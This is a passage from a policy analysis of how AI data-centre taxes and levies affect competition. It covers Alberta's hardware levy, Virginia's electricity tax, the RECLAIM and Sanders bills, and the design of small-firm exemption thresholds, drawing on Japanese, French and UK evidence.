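| Version of the credit | What the challenger receives | Value today |
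|---|---|---|
| Refundable | $9 million now | $9 million |
| Transferable | $8.1 million now, from the buyer | $8.1 million |
| Carried forward for five years, with 5% interest | $11.5 million off its tax in year five | $5.7 million |
| Carried forward for five years, without interest | $9 million off its tax in year five | $4.5 million |
| Carried forward, but never used | Nothing | Nothing |

A transferable credit costs the government as much as a refund, because the buyer's tax falls by the full $9 million. The buyer, which may well be a profitable incumbent, keeps the difference between that amount and the price it paid for the credit. The United States made many clean-energy credits transferable in 2022, and small sellers have generally had to accept lower prices than large ones.

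However, a fully refundable credit would defeat the purpose of Alberta's levy. The province would collect $9 million from each company and give it all back, through either a refund or a lower tax bill. With a non-refundable credit, all the extra revenue comes from companies whose levy is larger than their income tax. Some of these are multinationals that the government wants to reach because they report their profits elsewhere, but others are young companies that really are losing money.

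A capped refund would better separate smaller companies from hyperscalers. If Alberta refunded up to $2 million a year to each corporate group, a company with $200 million of new hardware would get back its whole $1.8 million levy. A hyperscaler with $10 billion of hardware would owe $90 million and get back at most $2 million. Canada's federal research credit already makes a similar distinction. It pays cash to small Canadian-owned private companies but gives large companies a smaller credit that they can generally use only against tax.

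Some evidence suggests that this kind of support changes what small firms do. Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2020) studied Canadian private firms after a 2004 reform let more of them claim the research credit at its higher rate. Those firms raised their research spending by an average of 17%. But that credit was for spending, whereas a levy refund would give a company cash without requiring it to invest the money.

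### Other relief in the Alberta law

The 2% rate applies only to power from the existing grid. If a data centre pays for new power stations that supply it through the grid, the rate on that share of its power is 1%. Alberta's *Fiscal Measures Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* would set the rate at zero for power that does not come through the grid. This would reverse a December 2025 change in *Amendments to Bill 12*, which set a 1% rate on such power for any data centre with a grid connection.

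This greatly reduces the levy for a company that can build its own power station. If a data centre with $1 billion of new hardware takes 20% of its power from the grid and generates the rest on site, it owes $5.4 million a year under the December version and $1.8 million under the 2026 bill. A rival that depends on the grid owes $9 million. The lower rate makes sense if the aim is to protect the grid, but few challengers can afford to build a gas plant as well as a data centre.

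Small companies that rent space in a large data centre may owe a levy that they would usually avoid in a small one. Todd Coleman, the head of eStruxture, which provides buildings where customers install their own servers, expects those customers to pay the levy (Hemmadi, 2025, *Data centre firms want clarity on Alberta’s ‘surprise’ AI infrastructure levy*). eStruxture is building a 90-megawatt site, which is above the 75-megawatt threshold, so even a tenant with $60 million of servers there would owe $540,000 a year.

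Companies that buy used chips can owe more tax on them than the original owner. The law sets a used chip's estimated original cost at its resale price divided by a fixed percentage, which is 15% for chips in their third year or older. If a chip cost $30,000 new and sells for $12,000 in its third year, its estimated original cost is $80,000. The buyer owes $720 that year, compared with $270 for the first owner. The minister can replace an unreasonable estimate, but a small buyer would have to persuade officials to change it.

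The minister can also agree a separate payment schedule with a company for up to 25 years. The company must pay at least as much in total as it would under the formula in force when it signs. Such an agreement could protect the company from later increases in the levy, much like Ohio's long contracts. It could also help a challenger by delaying its payments, since the law does not require interest. At a 15% annual return, paying $9 million in ten years is equivalent to paying $2.2 million today. The effect on market concentration depends largely on whether the government offers these terms to challengers or mainly to the largest investors.

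### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia's electricity tax took effect on 1 July 2026. It will run for two years at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, with total collections capped at $600 million a year (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). In return, data centres keep their sales tax exemption on equipment until 2035. The tax and the exemption are legally separate, but a company cares about their combined effect.

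Most large operators still save a lot overall. A data centre with $5 billion of equipment that uses 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year pays $16.5 million in electricity tax. Without the exemption, Virginia's basic 5.3% sales tax would add $265 million to the cost of buying the equipment. If the data centre replaces all its equipment every five years, the exemption saves it $53 million a year, over three times what it pays in electricity tax. The ratio is similar for the whole state. TaxProf Blog puts the cost of the exemption at roughly three times the most that the electricity tax can raise, and describes the deal as essentially what industry lobbyists requested.

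The exemption generally requires an investment of at least $150 million and the creation of 50 jobs. Operators and tenants in a shared building can meet these conditions together, which helps smaller companies that rent space. A small operator with its own building may not qualify. It would then pay $5.3 million in sales tax on $100 million of chips, while a much larger competitor would pay none. Unlike Alberta's levy, Virginia's tax also covers electricity a company generates for itself, so building a power station does not reduce the bill.

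The $600 million limit could favour the largest users. Virginia refunds anything it collects above the limit. If it shares the refunds in proportion to what each company paid, a company's final bill is

*C* × *x* / *T*

where *C* is the limit, *x* is the company's electricity use and *T* is the use of all taxed data centres. When the company uses one more kilowatt-hour, its bill rises by *C* / *T* × (1 − *s*), where *s* is its share of total use. A large user therefore pays less for its next kilowatt-hour than a small one, because its extra use also increases the refund on everything else it uses.

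Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, calculates that collections would reach the limit at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If total use rose to 80 billion, the average tax after refunds would be 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. An entrant would pay almost that much for its next kilowatt-hour, while a company with 40% of total use would pay 0.45 cents. Both would first pay 1.1 cents and wait for the refund. The Virginia General Assembly decided that refunds would carry no interest, so the wait matters more to a company that borrows at a high rate.

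The exemption may not last until 2035. Andrews (2026) reports in *Senate, House pass $600M/year electricity consumption tax* that some state senators intend to keep trying to repeal it. If it were repealed early, companies that had already bought their equipment would have a saving that later buyers could not get.

### Taxing the incentives themselves

The RECLAIM Act, from Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, takes the opposite approach to Virginia's. States could still offer tax breaks to large AI data centres, but the federal government would charge the companies an equal amount, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*. A company that saved $265 million in Virginia sales tax would owe the federal government $265 million.

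The bill could remove much of the advantage that Ohio's contracts give Meta, Google and Amazon. In the earlier example with a 7% sales tax, a contract holder paid $35 million less on $1 billion of chips than a company with a new project. With a 100% federal tax on what each company saved, the contract holder would owe $70 million to Washington. The newer company would owe $35 million to Ohio and $35 million to Washington, for the same total. At a 50% federal rate, half of the $35 million gap would remain.

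Congress could do this even though Ohio cannot easily cancel the contracts itself. But a tax that covered only new agreements would make the old contracts even more valuable, because new projects would no longer get any net benefit from state incentives. Whether the tax covers existing contracts therefore matters more for competition than its 100% rate.

States would probably stop offering the exemptions, since the money would go to Washington instead of the companies they wanted to attract. They could still compete in ways that are harder to tax, such as building a road to the site or charging less for electricity, and officials would have to decide how much of this counted as an incentive. States without a sales tax, such as Oregon, would also have an advantage, because companies there would have no sales tax exemption to count. Large companies with sites in many states could exploit these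 differences more easily than a challenger with only one site.

The RECLAIM Act would also upset Virginia's compromise. If federal officials counted the sales tax exemption but did not subtract the electricity tax, a large data centre would effectively pay both the full sales tax and the electricity tax. Congress could avoid this by taxing only the net benefit, but states would then have a reason to describe other taxes as payment for their incentives.

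### Credits for safety spending

Governments could also use a credit to encourage companies to spend more on safety. Suppose a country lets each developer subtract 20% of its safety spending from its compute levy. An incumbent that already spends $500 million a year would save $100 million without changing anything. A challenger that spends $5 million would save $1 million.

The government would waste less money if it rewarded only increases in safety spending. If the incumbent spent $450 million in the base year and $500 million now, a 20% credit on the increase would be worth $10 million. An entrant with no earlier spending would still get the full credit on its first $5 million. This design would favour newer companies, but it would penalise a company that had invested heavily in safety before the credit existed.

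A non-refundable credit for safety spending under a hardware levy would not help a start-up that rents its computing, because the start-up owes no levy for the credit to reduce. To include such companies, the government would have to make the credit refundable or let them use it against another tax, such as payroll tax.

Officials would also have to decide what counts as safety spending. A developer could claim for security guards at a data centre, or for research that makes its model both safer and more profitable. The US research credit has already caused a similar dispute. According to Akin, members of Congress from both parties asked the Treasury in October 2026 to examine reports that companies were claiming the credit for the costs of developing data centres. Large companies can afford tax advisers who know how to describe ordinary spending in the most favourable way.

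### Exemptions for meeting a standard

Faivre and Cen's idea of a tax reduction for models that do well on benchmarks would reward results instead of spending. Its effect on market concentration would depend heavily on the cost of proving those results. Suppose the government cuts the levy by 20% for developers whose models pass a safety test, and preparing for the test costs any developer $3 million. An incumbent that owes $200 million would save $40 million. A challenger that owes $5 million would save only $1 million, so it would do better to pay the full levy.

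In general, taking the test is worthwhile only if the levy is larger than

*F* / *d*

where *F* is the fixed cost of the test and *d* is the fraction by which the government reduces the levy. Here the minimum is $15 million, which under a 2% hardware levy means owning $750 million of chips. A larger reduction would lower the minimum but also give the incumbent more.

Faivre and Cen argue that even small firms can often meet new tax obligations without hiring a separate compliance team. This is a good argument for a levy officials can calculate from an electricity meter, but a weaker one for a safety-based exemption, because the company would have to produce much the same evidence a safety regulator would demand.

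Reducing the fixed cost of testing is probably the best way to keep such exemptions open to small firms. A public laboratory could run the tests for free, or the government could refund the first $3 million of testing costs. The government could also let a company that builds on another developer's model rely on that developer's test results, but the company would still need at least a short new test because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

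The green-building exception in Senator Warner's bill raises the same problem. For a profitable company, keeping bonus depreciation is worth about $29 million on $1 billion of chips. If the green-building rating added $2 million to the cost of a site of any size, the company would recover that cost only at sites where it installed at least $69 million of chips. A neocloud that leases its building would also depend on its landlord to get the rating.

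### The Sanders bill and payment in shares

Senator Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would collect shares instead of cash. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. Companies under common control would count as one. Because the test is based on receipts rather than profit, a loss-making neocloud could owe the tax.

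Each company would issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and every existing owner's percentage would halve. If *S* is the number of existing shares and *G* is the number that the Treasury already holds, the company issues

*S* − 2*G*

new shares. For example, if the Treasury already held 10 million of the 100 million shares, the company would issue 80 million more, and the Treasury would have 90 million out of 180 million.

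On a literal reading of the bill, only the Treasury's own shares would count. The US Commerce Department took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. If Intel fell under the bill while the department still held that stake, the Treasury would get 50%, the department's stake would shrink to about 5%, and the federal government would own about 55%. Shares held by a state pension fund would not count either.

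The bill would not count shares that belong to a foundation as public ownership either. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. On those figures, the bill would reduce the foundation's share to 13% and the other investors' from 74% to 37%. If the foundation's shares counted as public ownership, OpenAI would issue fewer new shares, and the other investors would keep 50%. The argument for counting them is that the foundation already has a public purpose, but the public has no control over how it spends its money.

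A parent company would get no credit for its shares in its AI business, and it could not keep them. The bill would give companies 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else they do, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business. Alphabet, for example, could no longer use its advertising profits to pay for AI research. The separation could help challengers more than the share tax would, because incumbents would lose one of their main sources of money.

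The bill could also cut off the challengers' funding. It would bar any company with another line of business from holding an AI company. If "held" includes minority stakes, Amazon and Google would have to give up their investments in Anthropic. Smaller developers that rely on money from large technology companies would then have to find other investors just as the bill made their shares less attractive.

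### What payment in shares does for firms short of cash

A developer that can pay a levy in shares doesn't need to find the cash immediately. With a 3% receipts tax, a loss-making developer with $250 million of receipts would have to find $7.5 million a year. Under the Sanders bill, it could pay in shares without borrowing or cutting its research budget. But its owners would lose much more, about $1 billion if the company was worth $2 billion.

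The problem would return when the developer needed more money. Sanders describes the tax as one-time, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, but whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to issue an equal number to the Treasury. Selling shares to new investors would therefore dilute the stakes of the founders and earlier investors, but not the Treasury's.

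The table shows how much of the company its original owners would keep if it repeatedly sold a 20% stake to new investors.

| Funding rounds after the tax | Original owners' share without the bill | Original owners' share with the bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| One | 80% | 30% |
| Two | 64% | 18% |
| Three | 51% | 11% |

An incumbent that funds its growth from profits would stay on the first row of the table, while a challenger that had to sell shares every year would move quickly down it. The rule also covers shares given to staff, so incumbents would not escape it entirely. But a profitable company could pay its staff in cash instead, which a start-up often cannot do. Congress could reduce the disadvantage to challengers by exempting shares that a company sells to raise new money.

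The bill also gives successful challengers a reason to sell to an incumbent. The owners of a $2 billion company with $199 million in receipts would lose about half of its value soon after receipts passed $200 million. If an incumbent that had already paid the tax bought the company for $2 billion in cash, the owners would keep the full price. Competition authorities could block the largest of these deals, but probably not all of them.

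After the tax, one public fund would own half of every large AI company. If one of these companies cut its prices to win customers from another, the fund would gain on one investment and lose on the other, so it would have less reason than an ordinary owner to support such cuts. The bill would forbid the fund's managers from using their votes to coordinate competitors and would make fair competition one of their goals. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute doubts that the government could stay neutral, because it would own part of companies that it also buys from, taxes and investigates. Companies just below the $200 million limit would have the most reason to worry, since the government would regulate them while owning half of their largest rivals.

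## Setting an exemption for small firms

The Sanders bill exempts companies with up to $200 million in yearly AI receipts. Congress could put the same limit into a levy that companies pay in cash. The effect on competition would depend on whether a firm that passes the limit also owes the levy on its first $200 million.

### Three designs

Write *R* for a firm's yearly receipts, *T* for the limit and *t* for the rate. Under a notch, a firm above the limit pays on all its receipts:

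*t* × *R*

With an allowance, it pays only on the excess:

*t* × (*R* − *T*)

Graduated rates add more limits, with a higher rate on the receipts above each one. With three limits and three rates, the firm pays

*t*₁ × (*R* − *T*₁) + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*R* − *T*₂) + (*t*₃ − *t*₂) × (*R* − *T*₃)

leaving out any term whose limit the firm has not reached. The table compares a 3% notch and a 3% allowance, both at $200 million, with graduated rates of 1% above $200 million, 2% above $1 billion and 3% above $10 billion.

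| Yearly receipts | Notch | Allowance | Graduated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $201 million | $6.03 million | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| $500 million | $15 million | $9 million | $3 million |
| $2 billion | $60 million | $54 million | $28 million |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.494 billion | $1.388 billion |

Graduated rates work this way only if each rate applies just to the receipts above its own threshold. If passing $10 billion raised the rate from 2% to 3% on all of a firm's receipts, its levy would jump by $100 million at that point, creating a new notch.

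At a constant 20% margin, a firm with $200 million of receipts earns $40 million and owes nothing. If it grows past the limit under the notch, it keeps 17 cents of every dollar of receipts, including the first $200 million. It needs about $235 million of receipts to earn $40 million again, so it gains nothing by growing to any size in between. For a margin *m*, the firm has to reach

*T* × *m* / (*m* − *t*)

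The range is much wider for firms with thin margins. It extends to $216 million at a 40% margin, $286 million at 10%, and $500 million at 5%. A neocloud with high costs would therefore have more reason to stay small than a developer with a popular model.

Fast growth makes the notch less important. A firm that doubles its receipts every year grows from $200 million to $235 million in about 12 weeks, and its investors probably wouldn't want it to stop at $200 million. It might still move a few invoices from December to January, because finishing the year at $199 million instead of $205 million would save it $6.15 million.

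With an allowance, the firm keeps 17 cents of each extra dollar and never loses by growing. The drawback is that the largest payers get the allowance too, although the $6 million it saves them is only 0.4% of what a firm with $50 billion of receipts would otherwise owe. The government could recover that money by shrinking the allowance by $1 for every dollar of receipts above $200 million. The allowance would then disappear at $400 million. Firms between the two limits would pay 6% on each extra dollar, so a firm with a 5% margin would lose money by growing through that range.

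### Which firms grow and which sell

All three designs protect entrants. A firm with $100 million of receipts pays nothing, while a larger rival pays up to 3%. If the rival raises its prices to cover the levy, the entrant can charge more too, although its cloud bill may also rise.

The notch can stop an entrant from becoming a serious challenger. Suppose a firm with $200 million of receipts and a 20% margin could win customers worth another $30 million. The new customers would add $6 million to its profit before the levy, but the firm would then owe a levy of $6.9 million, so it would do better to turn them away. An incumbent that already pays the levy would earn $5.1 million from the same customers after paying it. The notch therefore moves business from the challenger to the incumbent even though both face the same rate.

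The exemption also affects takeovers. If an incumbent buys an exempt firm with $190 million of receipts, those receipts become taxable and the incumbent owes an extra $5.7 million a year, which makes the firm slightly less attractive to buy. Once the firm's receipts pass $200 million, it pays the full 3% whether or not it is sold, so the levy no longer discourages a sale. The owners may then even prefer to sell, because the incumbent already has staff who deal with the levy.

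An allowance keeps some of this protection for independent firms of any size. A challenger with $2 billion of receipts saves $6 million a year by staying independent, because a merged company would get only one allowance. With the graduated rates in the table, staying independent saves $32 million, because an incumbent in the top band would pay 3% on all $2 billion. Even the larger saving is only 1.6% of the challenger's receipts, so it would rarely stop an incumbent from buying a challenger whose model or staff it badly wanted.

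### Japanese firms that split

Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, studied Japan's value-added tax, which began in 1989 at 3%. A firm normally owed the tax it collected from customers minus the tax it paid to suppliers. Firms with yearly sales below ¥500 million (about $3.3 million) could use a simpler method. Most could assume that taxed purchases made up 80% of their sales and so owe 0.6% of sales.

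This simplified the tax calculation rather than exempting firms, but it saved money for firms that bought less than the method assumed. An average manufacturer's purchases were about 65% of its sales, so it would normally have owed 1.05% of its sales in tax. If its sales were just below the limit, the simpler method saved it about ¥2.3 million ($15,000) a year.

Onji compared the sizes of about 15,000 companies in corporate groups before and after the tax began. After adjusting for changes in their industries, ages and other characteristics, he found more companies just below ¥500 million and fewer between about ¥560 million and ¥1.08 billion. He found no such change in the same comparison ten years later, when the ¥500 million limit no longer existed.

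To test whether groups were splitting their companies, he then looked at 7,619 subsidiaries founded by listed companies from 1985 to 1998. He estimated that the tax explained 10.7% to 12.7% of the companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991. One trucking group founded a company in November 1988 with the same address, telephone number and head as an existing subsidiary. Their combined sales were ¥529 million, so a single company would have been just over the limit.

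The splitting cost the government about ¥22 billion ($152 million) in 1990, only 3.4% of the revenue it lost by taxing small businesses more lightly. Most of the loss came from companies that would have been below the limit without splitting. Parliament lowered the limit to ¥400 million in 1991 and ¥200 million in 1997.

Firms may stay below a limit to avoid compliance costs as well as the tax. Suzuki and Kawakubo (2021), in *Are SMEs Avoiding Compliance Costs?*, used later changes in Japan's tax rate and limits to separate these motives, and their evidence from manufacturers suggests that compliance costs were the main one. An allowance removes the jump in tax but not the new paperwork. A firm that owes only $30,000 at $201 million of receipts could spend more on preparing the return than on the levy. The government could keep the return short for firms near the limit.

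The Japanese result probably applies well to companies that own data centres. Groups often split off their transport divisions, which could run separately. Data centres can also run separately, and lenders often already want each one in its own company. Under the notch, a cloud provider with $1 billion of receipts could avoid $30 million a year by splitting into five companies with $200 million each. Under an allowance, the same split would still save $24 million. Both calculations assume that the law counts the five companies separately.

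A developer would find it harder to split into separate companies because all its products may depend on one model. It could put its chatbot and its business services in different companies, but they would have to share the cost of training the model. In Japan, mostly smaller groups responded, because $15,000 mattered to them. Savings of millions of dollars could attract larger groups.

### French firms that stopped at 49 employees

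French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and take on several other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records for all French firms and based its main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. It found many more firms with 49 employees than with 50. About 12% of the firms with 49 employees kept that number for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

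In most countries, the number of firms falls smoothly as firm size increases. Garicano and colleagues measured how far France departed from that pattern and calculated the cost that would explain it. They estimated that the rules cost firms above the limit the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. The jump in cost at the 50th employee was only about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage, or 0.4% of payroll. The notch in the AI example is much larger, at 3% of receipts.

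The study estimates a total loss of 3.4% of GDP because French wages cannot fall far enough to offset the rules, which raises unemployment. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3%. Nearly all of that is the cost of following the rules, and lost output accounts for a loss of only 0.02% of GDP. A levy would turn much of the cost into government revenue, so these totals overstate the harm from a similar notch in a levy.

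The effects on firm size are more relevant to concentration. In the version with flexible wages, the rules make small firms 9% larger and large firms 2.5% smaller. More people therefore work for firms that would be less successful without the rules. An AI levy could also reduce the largest firms' market share without producing stronger rivals.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, estimate that the same French rules also reduce innovation in the country's economy by 5% to 6%. A firm just below the limit gains less from a better product if higher sales would make it subject to the extra duties. They found this effect only for small improvements, not for major breakthroughs. A notch might therefore discourage a company that gradually improves an AI tool for accountants more than a developer trying to build the world's best model.

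The owner of a small French factory may be happy to run it with 49 employees for years, but venture capital investors usually need an AI start-up to grow quickly to earn their money back. The French evidence therefore fits neoclouds and software companies with steady growth better than it fits start-ups. It also suggests that a notch would still cause harm even if the rules stopped firms from splitting, because the gap at 50 employees appeared among independent firms as well as subsidiaries.

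### The UK's allowances

The UK has taxed the balance sheets of large banks since 2011. *Bank levy review*, a government note on the 2014 Finance Bill, describes a full rate for short-term liabilities and a half rate for long-term liabilities and equity, "subject to a £20 billion allowance". Every bank that pays the levy gets the allowance. At a full rate of 0.1%, a bank with £21 billion of taxable short-term liabilities owes £1 million. Under a notch, which would tax the full £21 billion, it would owe £21 million. A bank with £500 billion owes £480 million instead of £500 million.

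An earlier government note, *Bank levy rates*, puts the number of affected banking groups and building societies at around 30. That is too few for a statistical test of whether banks stay below £20 billion, like the one Onji ran on Japanese companies. An AI levy on a few dozen large companies would be just as hard to study. The bank levy shows that a government can run an allowance for very large companies, but not how much the allowance helps smaller ones grow.

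An exemption may not protect AI challengers if the government later adds a second tax with a much lower threshold, as the UK did with banks. In 2016, it began to reduce the bank levy and introduced an extra 8% tax on bank profits above £25 million. The levy's £20 billion allowance did not change, but the new tax moved some of the burden to challengers. Some smaller banks that had never been large enough to pay the levy now owed it, while the largest banks got a lower levy rate in return. In 2023, the government cut the extra tax to 3% and raised its allowance to £100 million.

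### Restructuring around the limit

Faivre and Cen warn that size limits based on training compute or parameter count "are brittle and invite restructuring around the cutoff". A developer could relabel a system or slightly change its design so that it falls just outside the definition but does much the same job. For example, if a levy applied to training runs above a certain size, a developer could train a model in two stages and argue that each was a separate run.

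Faivre and Cen suggest two ways to avoid disputes over technical definitions, one of which is to tax something officials can observe, such as electricity, sales or profits. This would deal with the two-stage training run, but it could also tax activity that has little to do with the harm the government wants to reduce. It also would not stop firms from splitting, as they did in Japan, where the limit was based on ordinary sales.

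The other approach is to use the company's own marketing. If a company says it sells AI, the levy could apply to all its data-centre activity. Companies would then have a reason not to exaggerate. But this could favour incumbents. A start-up may need to call itself an AI company to raise money, while a large retailer or software company could stop using the term in its advertising and keep its customers.

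A limit that applies to each data centre separately is especially easy to avoid. Representative McDonald Rivet's bill, which has 32 Democratic cosponsors according to Akin, would withdraw tax breaks from data centres above 50 megawatts. Suppose a data centre at the limit holds $1.5 billion of chips. If the site grew past 50 megawatts, losing bonus depreciation would cost a profitable owner about $44 million, at the earlier estimate of $29 million per $1 billion. The owner could avoid this by building two 49-megawatt sites instead. Alberta's 75-megawatt limit creates a similar incentive.

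A hyperscaler can spread its work over many sites more easily than a challenger that can afford only one. Training the largest models is easier with many chips in one place, which limits how far a firm can spread that work. The chips that answer users' questions can be much further apart.

Judging a firm by its past receipts, as Japan did with sales from two years earlier, can also reduce manipulation. If an AI levy averaged receipts over the previous three years, delaying a few invoices in December would achieve little. Using past receipts would also give fast-growing entrants more time. If a firm's receipts triple every year and reach $150 million in 2027, Japan's rule would still exempt it in 2029, when its receipts would be $1.35 billion. With a notch, it would then owe 3% of more than $4 billion in 2030, so the delay would work better with an allowance or graduated rates.

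### Moving the limit as computing grows

Even a well-chosen limit can soon be out of date. Suppose a levy on computing exempts firms that use up to 100 units a year, and every firm quadruples its use each year.

| Year | Largest developer | Challenger | Entrant | Fixed limit | Limit that quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 160 | 20 | 100 | 400 |
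| 3 | 16,000 | 640 | 80 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 64,000 | 2,560 | 320 | 100 | 6,400 |

With the fixed limit, the challenger starts paying in the second year and the entrant in the fourth, although neither has gained on the largest developer. After three years, a levy that Congress designed for the largest companies would apply to every company.

A limit in dollars would last longer than a limit on computing because computing keeps getting cheaper. If a firm quadruples its computing each year while the price of each unit falls by 30%, its spending grows 2.8 times a year. Indexing the limit to inflation would not keep up with that growth. At 3% inflation, a $200 million limit would rise to only $219 million in three years, while the firm's spending would grow 22-fold.

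Governments often leave limits unchanged even when growth is much slower. The UK's apprenticeship levy takes 0.5% of an employer's payroll above £3 million. That threshold was the same in 2025 as in 2017, although average pay had risen by more than a third, so employers could start to owe the levy without adding staff.

A fixed limit is arguably reasonable if the levy is meant to correct harm, because a 50-megawatt data centre puts the same strain on the grid whether the largest one uses 100 megawatts or 1,000. For a capability levy, the limit might even have to fall. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model two years later with an eighth of the computing. The limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level to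 cover equally capable models, but raising it would do more to protect small firms. A government with both aims could set one limit for safety duties and another for the levy.

An indexed limit also has to follow growth that officials have measured. Suppose a law raises the limit fourfold each year, but firms only double their computing. By the fourth year, the largest developer uses 8,000 units and the limit is 6,400, so a firm four-fifths the size of the largest is exempt. In the fifth year, the limit rises to 25,600 and nobody pays.

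Congress could avoid this by setting the limit as a share of the market. If all taxable receipts came to $100 billion last year, a limit of 0.2% would be $200 million this year. If receipts grew to $280 billion, the limit would rise to $560 million. New entrants could also use this exemption, unlike the exemption for market shares in the tobacco settlement.

The limit would fall if the market shrank, and some small firms could then owe the levy in a bad year. Averaging over several years would make this less likely. Officials would also need to measure the whole market, including small firms that pay nothing. Most of these firms would only need to file a short yearly return.

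Another relative rule would tax only the top few firms, such as the five largest. This would keep the number of payers constant however quickly the market grew, and the largest company could not escape by shrinking a little. But the rule would create a large notch between fifth and sixth place. If both firms had about $10 billion of receipts, the fifth would owe $300 million and the sixth nothing, so the sixth would have a strong reason not to overtake the fifth.

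The rule could also make mergers between incumbents more harmful. If the two largest firms merged, they would form a stronger incumbent, and the sixth-largest firm, a challenger, would move up to fifth place and start to owe a $300 million levy.

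## Deciding which firms count as small

An exemption for small firms needs a definition of the firm as well as a size limit. A data centre with $20 million of receipts looks small if officials don't know that a hyperscaler rents half of it. A developer that rents $2 billion of computing a year looks small if officials count only the chips it owns. Under a careless definition, start-ups can end up paying a levy that Congress meant for their largest rivals, or those rivals can avoid it.

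### Small operators that sell to a hyperscaler

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff define a data centre broadly enough to cover a room of servers inside a larger building. They exclude several groups, including small local operators that do not sell data-centre services to a hyperscaler. Lautz and colleagues object that the staff do not define a small local operator. The staff also do not say which companies are hyperscalers, or whether a single small sale to one would end the exemption.

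Suppose it would. An operator with $18 million of receipts has some empty space, and a hyperscaler offers to rent it for $2 million a year. At a 15% margin, the contract would add $300,000 to the operator's profit. But the operator would then owe a 3% tax on all $20 million, or $600,000, so it would do better to leave the space empty. For a tax rate *t* and a margin *m*, the contract is worth taking only if the hyperscaler would provide more than

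*t* / *m*

of the operator's receipts, which is 20% here. If the site were already full, the hyperscaler would have to pay 31% more than the customer it replaced.

The rule therefore discourages small operators from renting a little space to hyperscalers, but not from renting them most of a site. This could leave more computing for start-ups to rent, but it also makes it harder for small operators to grow, because banks are more willing to finance a new building if a very large company has agreed to rent part of it.

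Without such a condition, a hyperscaler could avoid the tax by renting from hundreds of exempt operators. Congress could prevent that by taxing only what the operator earns from hyperscalers. The operator in the example would then owe $60,000 and would still gain from the contract. The operator would need to know which of its customers were hyperscalers, including any that bought through a reseller. Each customer could sign a certificate saying whether it belonged to a hyperscaler's group, and pay the penalty itself if the certificate was false. American shops already rely on similar certificates when a customer buys goods tax-free for resale.

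Public Citizen supports the exemption for small data centres "unless they share data with hyperscalers". That condition is broader than the staff's, because an operator that stores its backups in Amazon's cloud shares data with a hyperscaler without selling it anything. Public Citizen also suggests that small data centres register with the US Internal Revenue Service, or that hyperscalers register any small data centres they already own. The second option would be cheaper because there are far fewer hyperscalers than small data centres.

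It is unclear whether Wyden's October draft keeps the exclusion, because neither the Senate Finance Committee's announcement nor Mayer Brown's summary mentions an exclusion for small operators or corporate IT departments. If the draft combines the August exclusion with its new higher rate for data centres that hyperscalers use, a single contract with a hyperscaler could move a small operator from no tax to the top rate. At an assumed top rate of 6%, the operator in the example would owe $1.2 million.

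The Cato Institute describes a 25-megawatt limit in the draft's rule on private real estate investment trusts. That limit would be a generous definition of "small" for the receipts tax, because a 25-megawatt data centre would hold $750 million of chips if, as in the earlier example, a 50-megawatt one holds $1.5 billion.

### IT departments that start selling AI

The August paper also excludes a small corporate IT department if the company owns it directly to serve its own workforce and does not sell AI, cloud computing or similar services. An insurer with $20 million of servers would lose the exclusion for all of them if it started selling its claims-checking AI to other insurers for $500,000 a year.

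Under a 3% receipts tax, this mistake would cost the insurer at most $15,000, because the rest of its computing brings in no data-centre receipts. If Congress put the same exclusion into a 2% hardware levy, the insurer would owe $400,000, or four fifths of its new sales. A fairer rule would tax only the share of the servers that outside customers use.

The other conditions could also wrongly deny firms the exclusion. A company that leases its servers could fail because it does not own them directly, and a hospital could fail because its computers serve patients as well as staff. However, a bank with $3 billion of its own AI servers is too large for the exclusion but would still owe nothing, because it has no receipts from them and is far below the $25 billion test for deemed receipts.

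The energy bill that the Senate passed in November uses a test based on a building's purpose rather than what its owner sells. According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), the bill's protections for electricity customers would not count computing equipment that is ancillary to a facility with another main purpose. The insurer's server room would therefore stay outside the rules even after the insurer began to sell AI.

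Wyoming had a similar problem with a bill to tax data centres at the higher property tax rate for factories. A working draft from the Wyoming Legislature (2026) copied its definition of a data centre from the state's sales tax law, and a staff comment warned that the definition could cover small operations or even a server room. The definition also allows a data centre's client to be another unit of the same business.

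A legislative committee responded on 30 November by adding a minimum size of one acre, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Legislators Advance Bill To Tax Big Data Centers Like Factories* (2026). Representative J.R. Riggins asked whether the minimum applied to each building or to the whole site, since a company could keep every building on a five-acre site below an acre. Senator Cale Case replied that developers would not go to that trouble to avoid a difference of two percentage points in the share of a property's value that the state taxes. He may well be right about the largest projects, since avoiding that difference on a $1 billion site with a local tax rate of 7% would save only $1.4 million a year.

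Floor area is still a poor measure of AI computing. A building just under an acre that draws 300 watts per square foot uses about 13 megawatts and could hold roughly $390 million of chips. The minimum would exempt the office server room that worried the committee, but also a fairly large AI data centre.

### Start-ups that rent and universities

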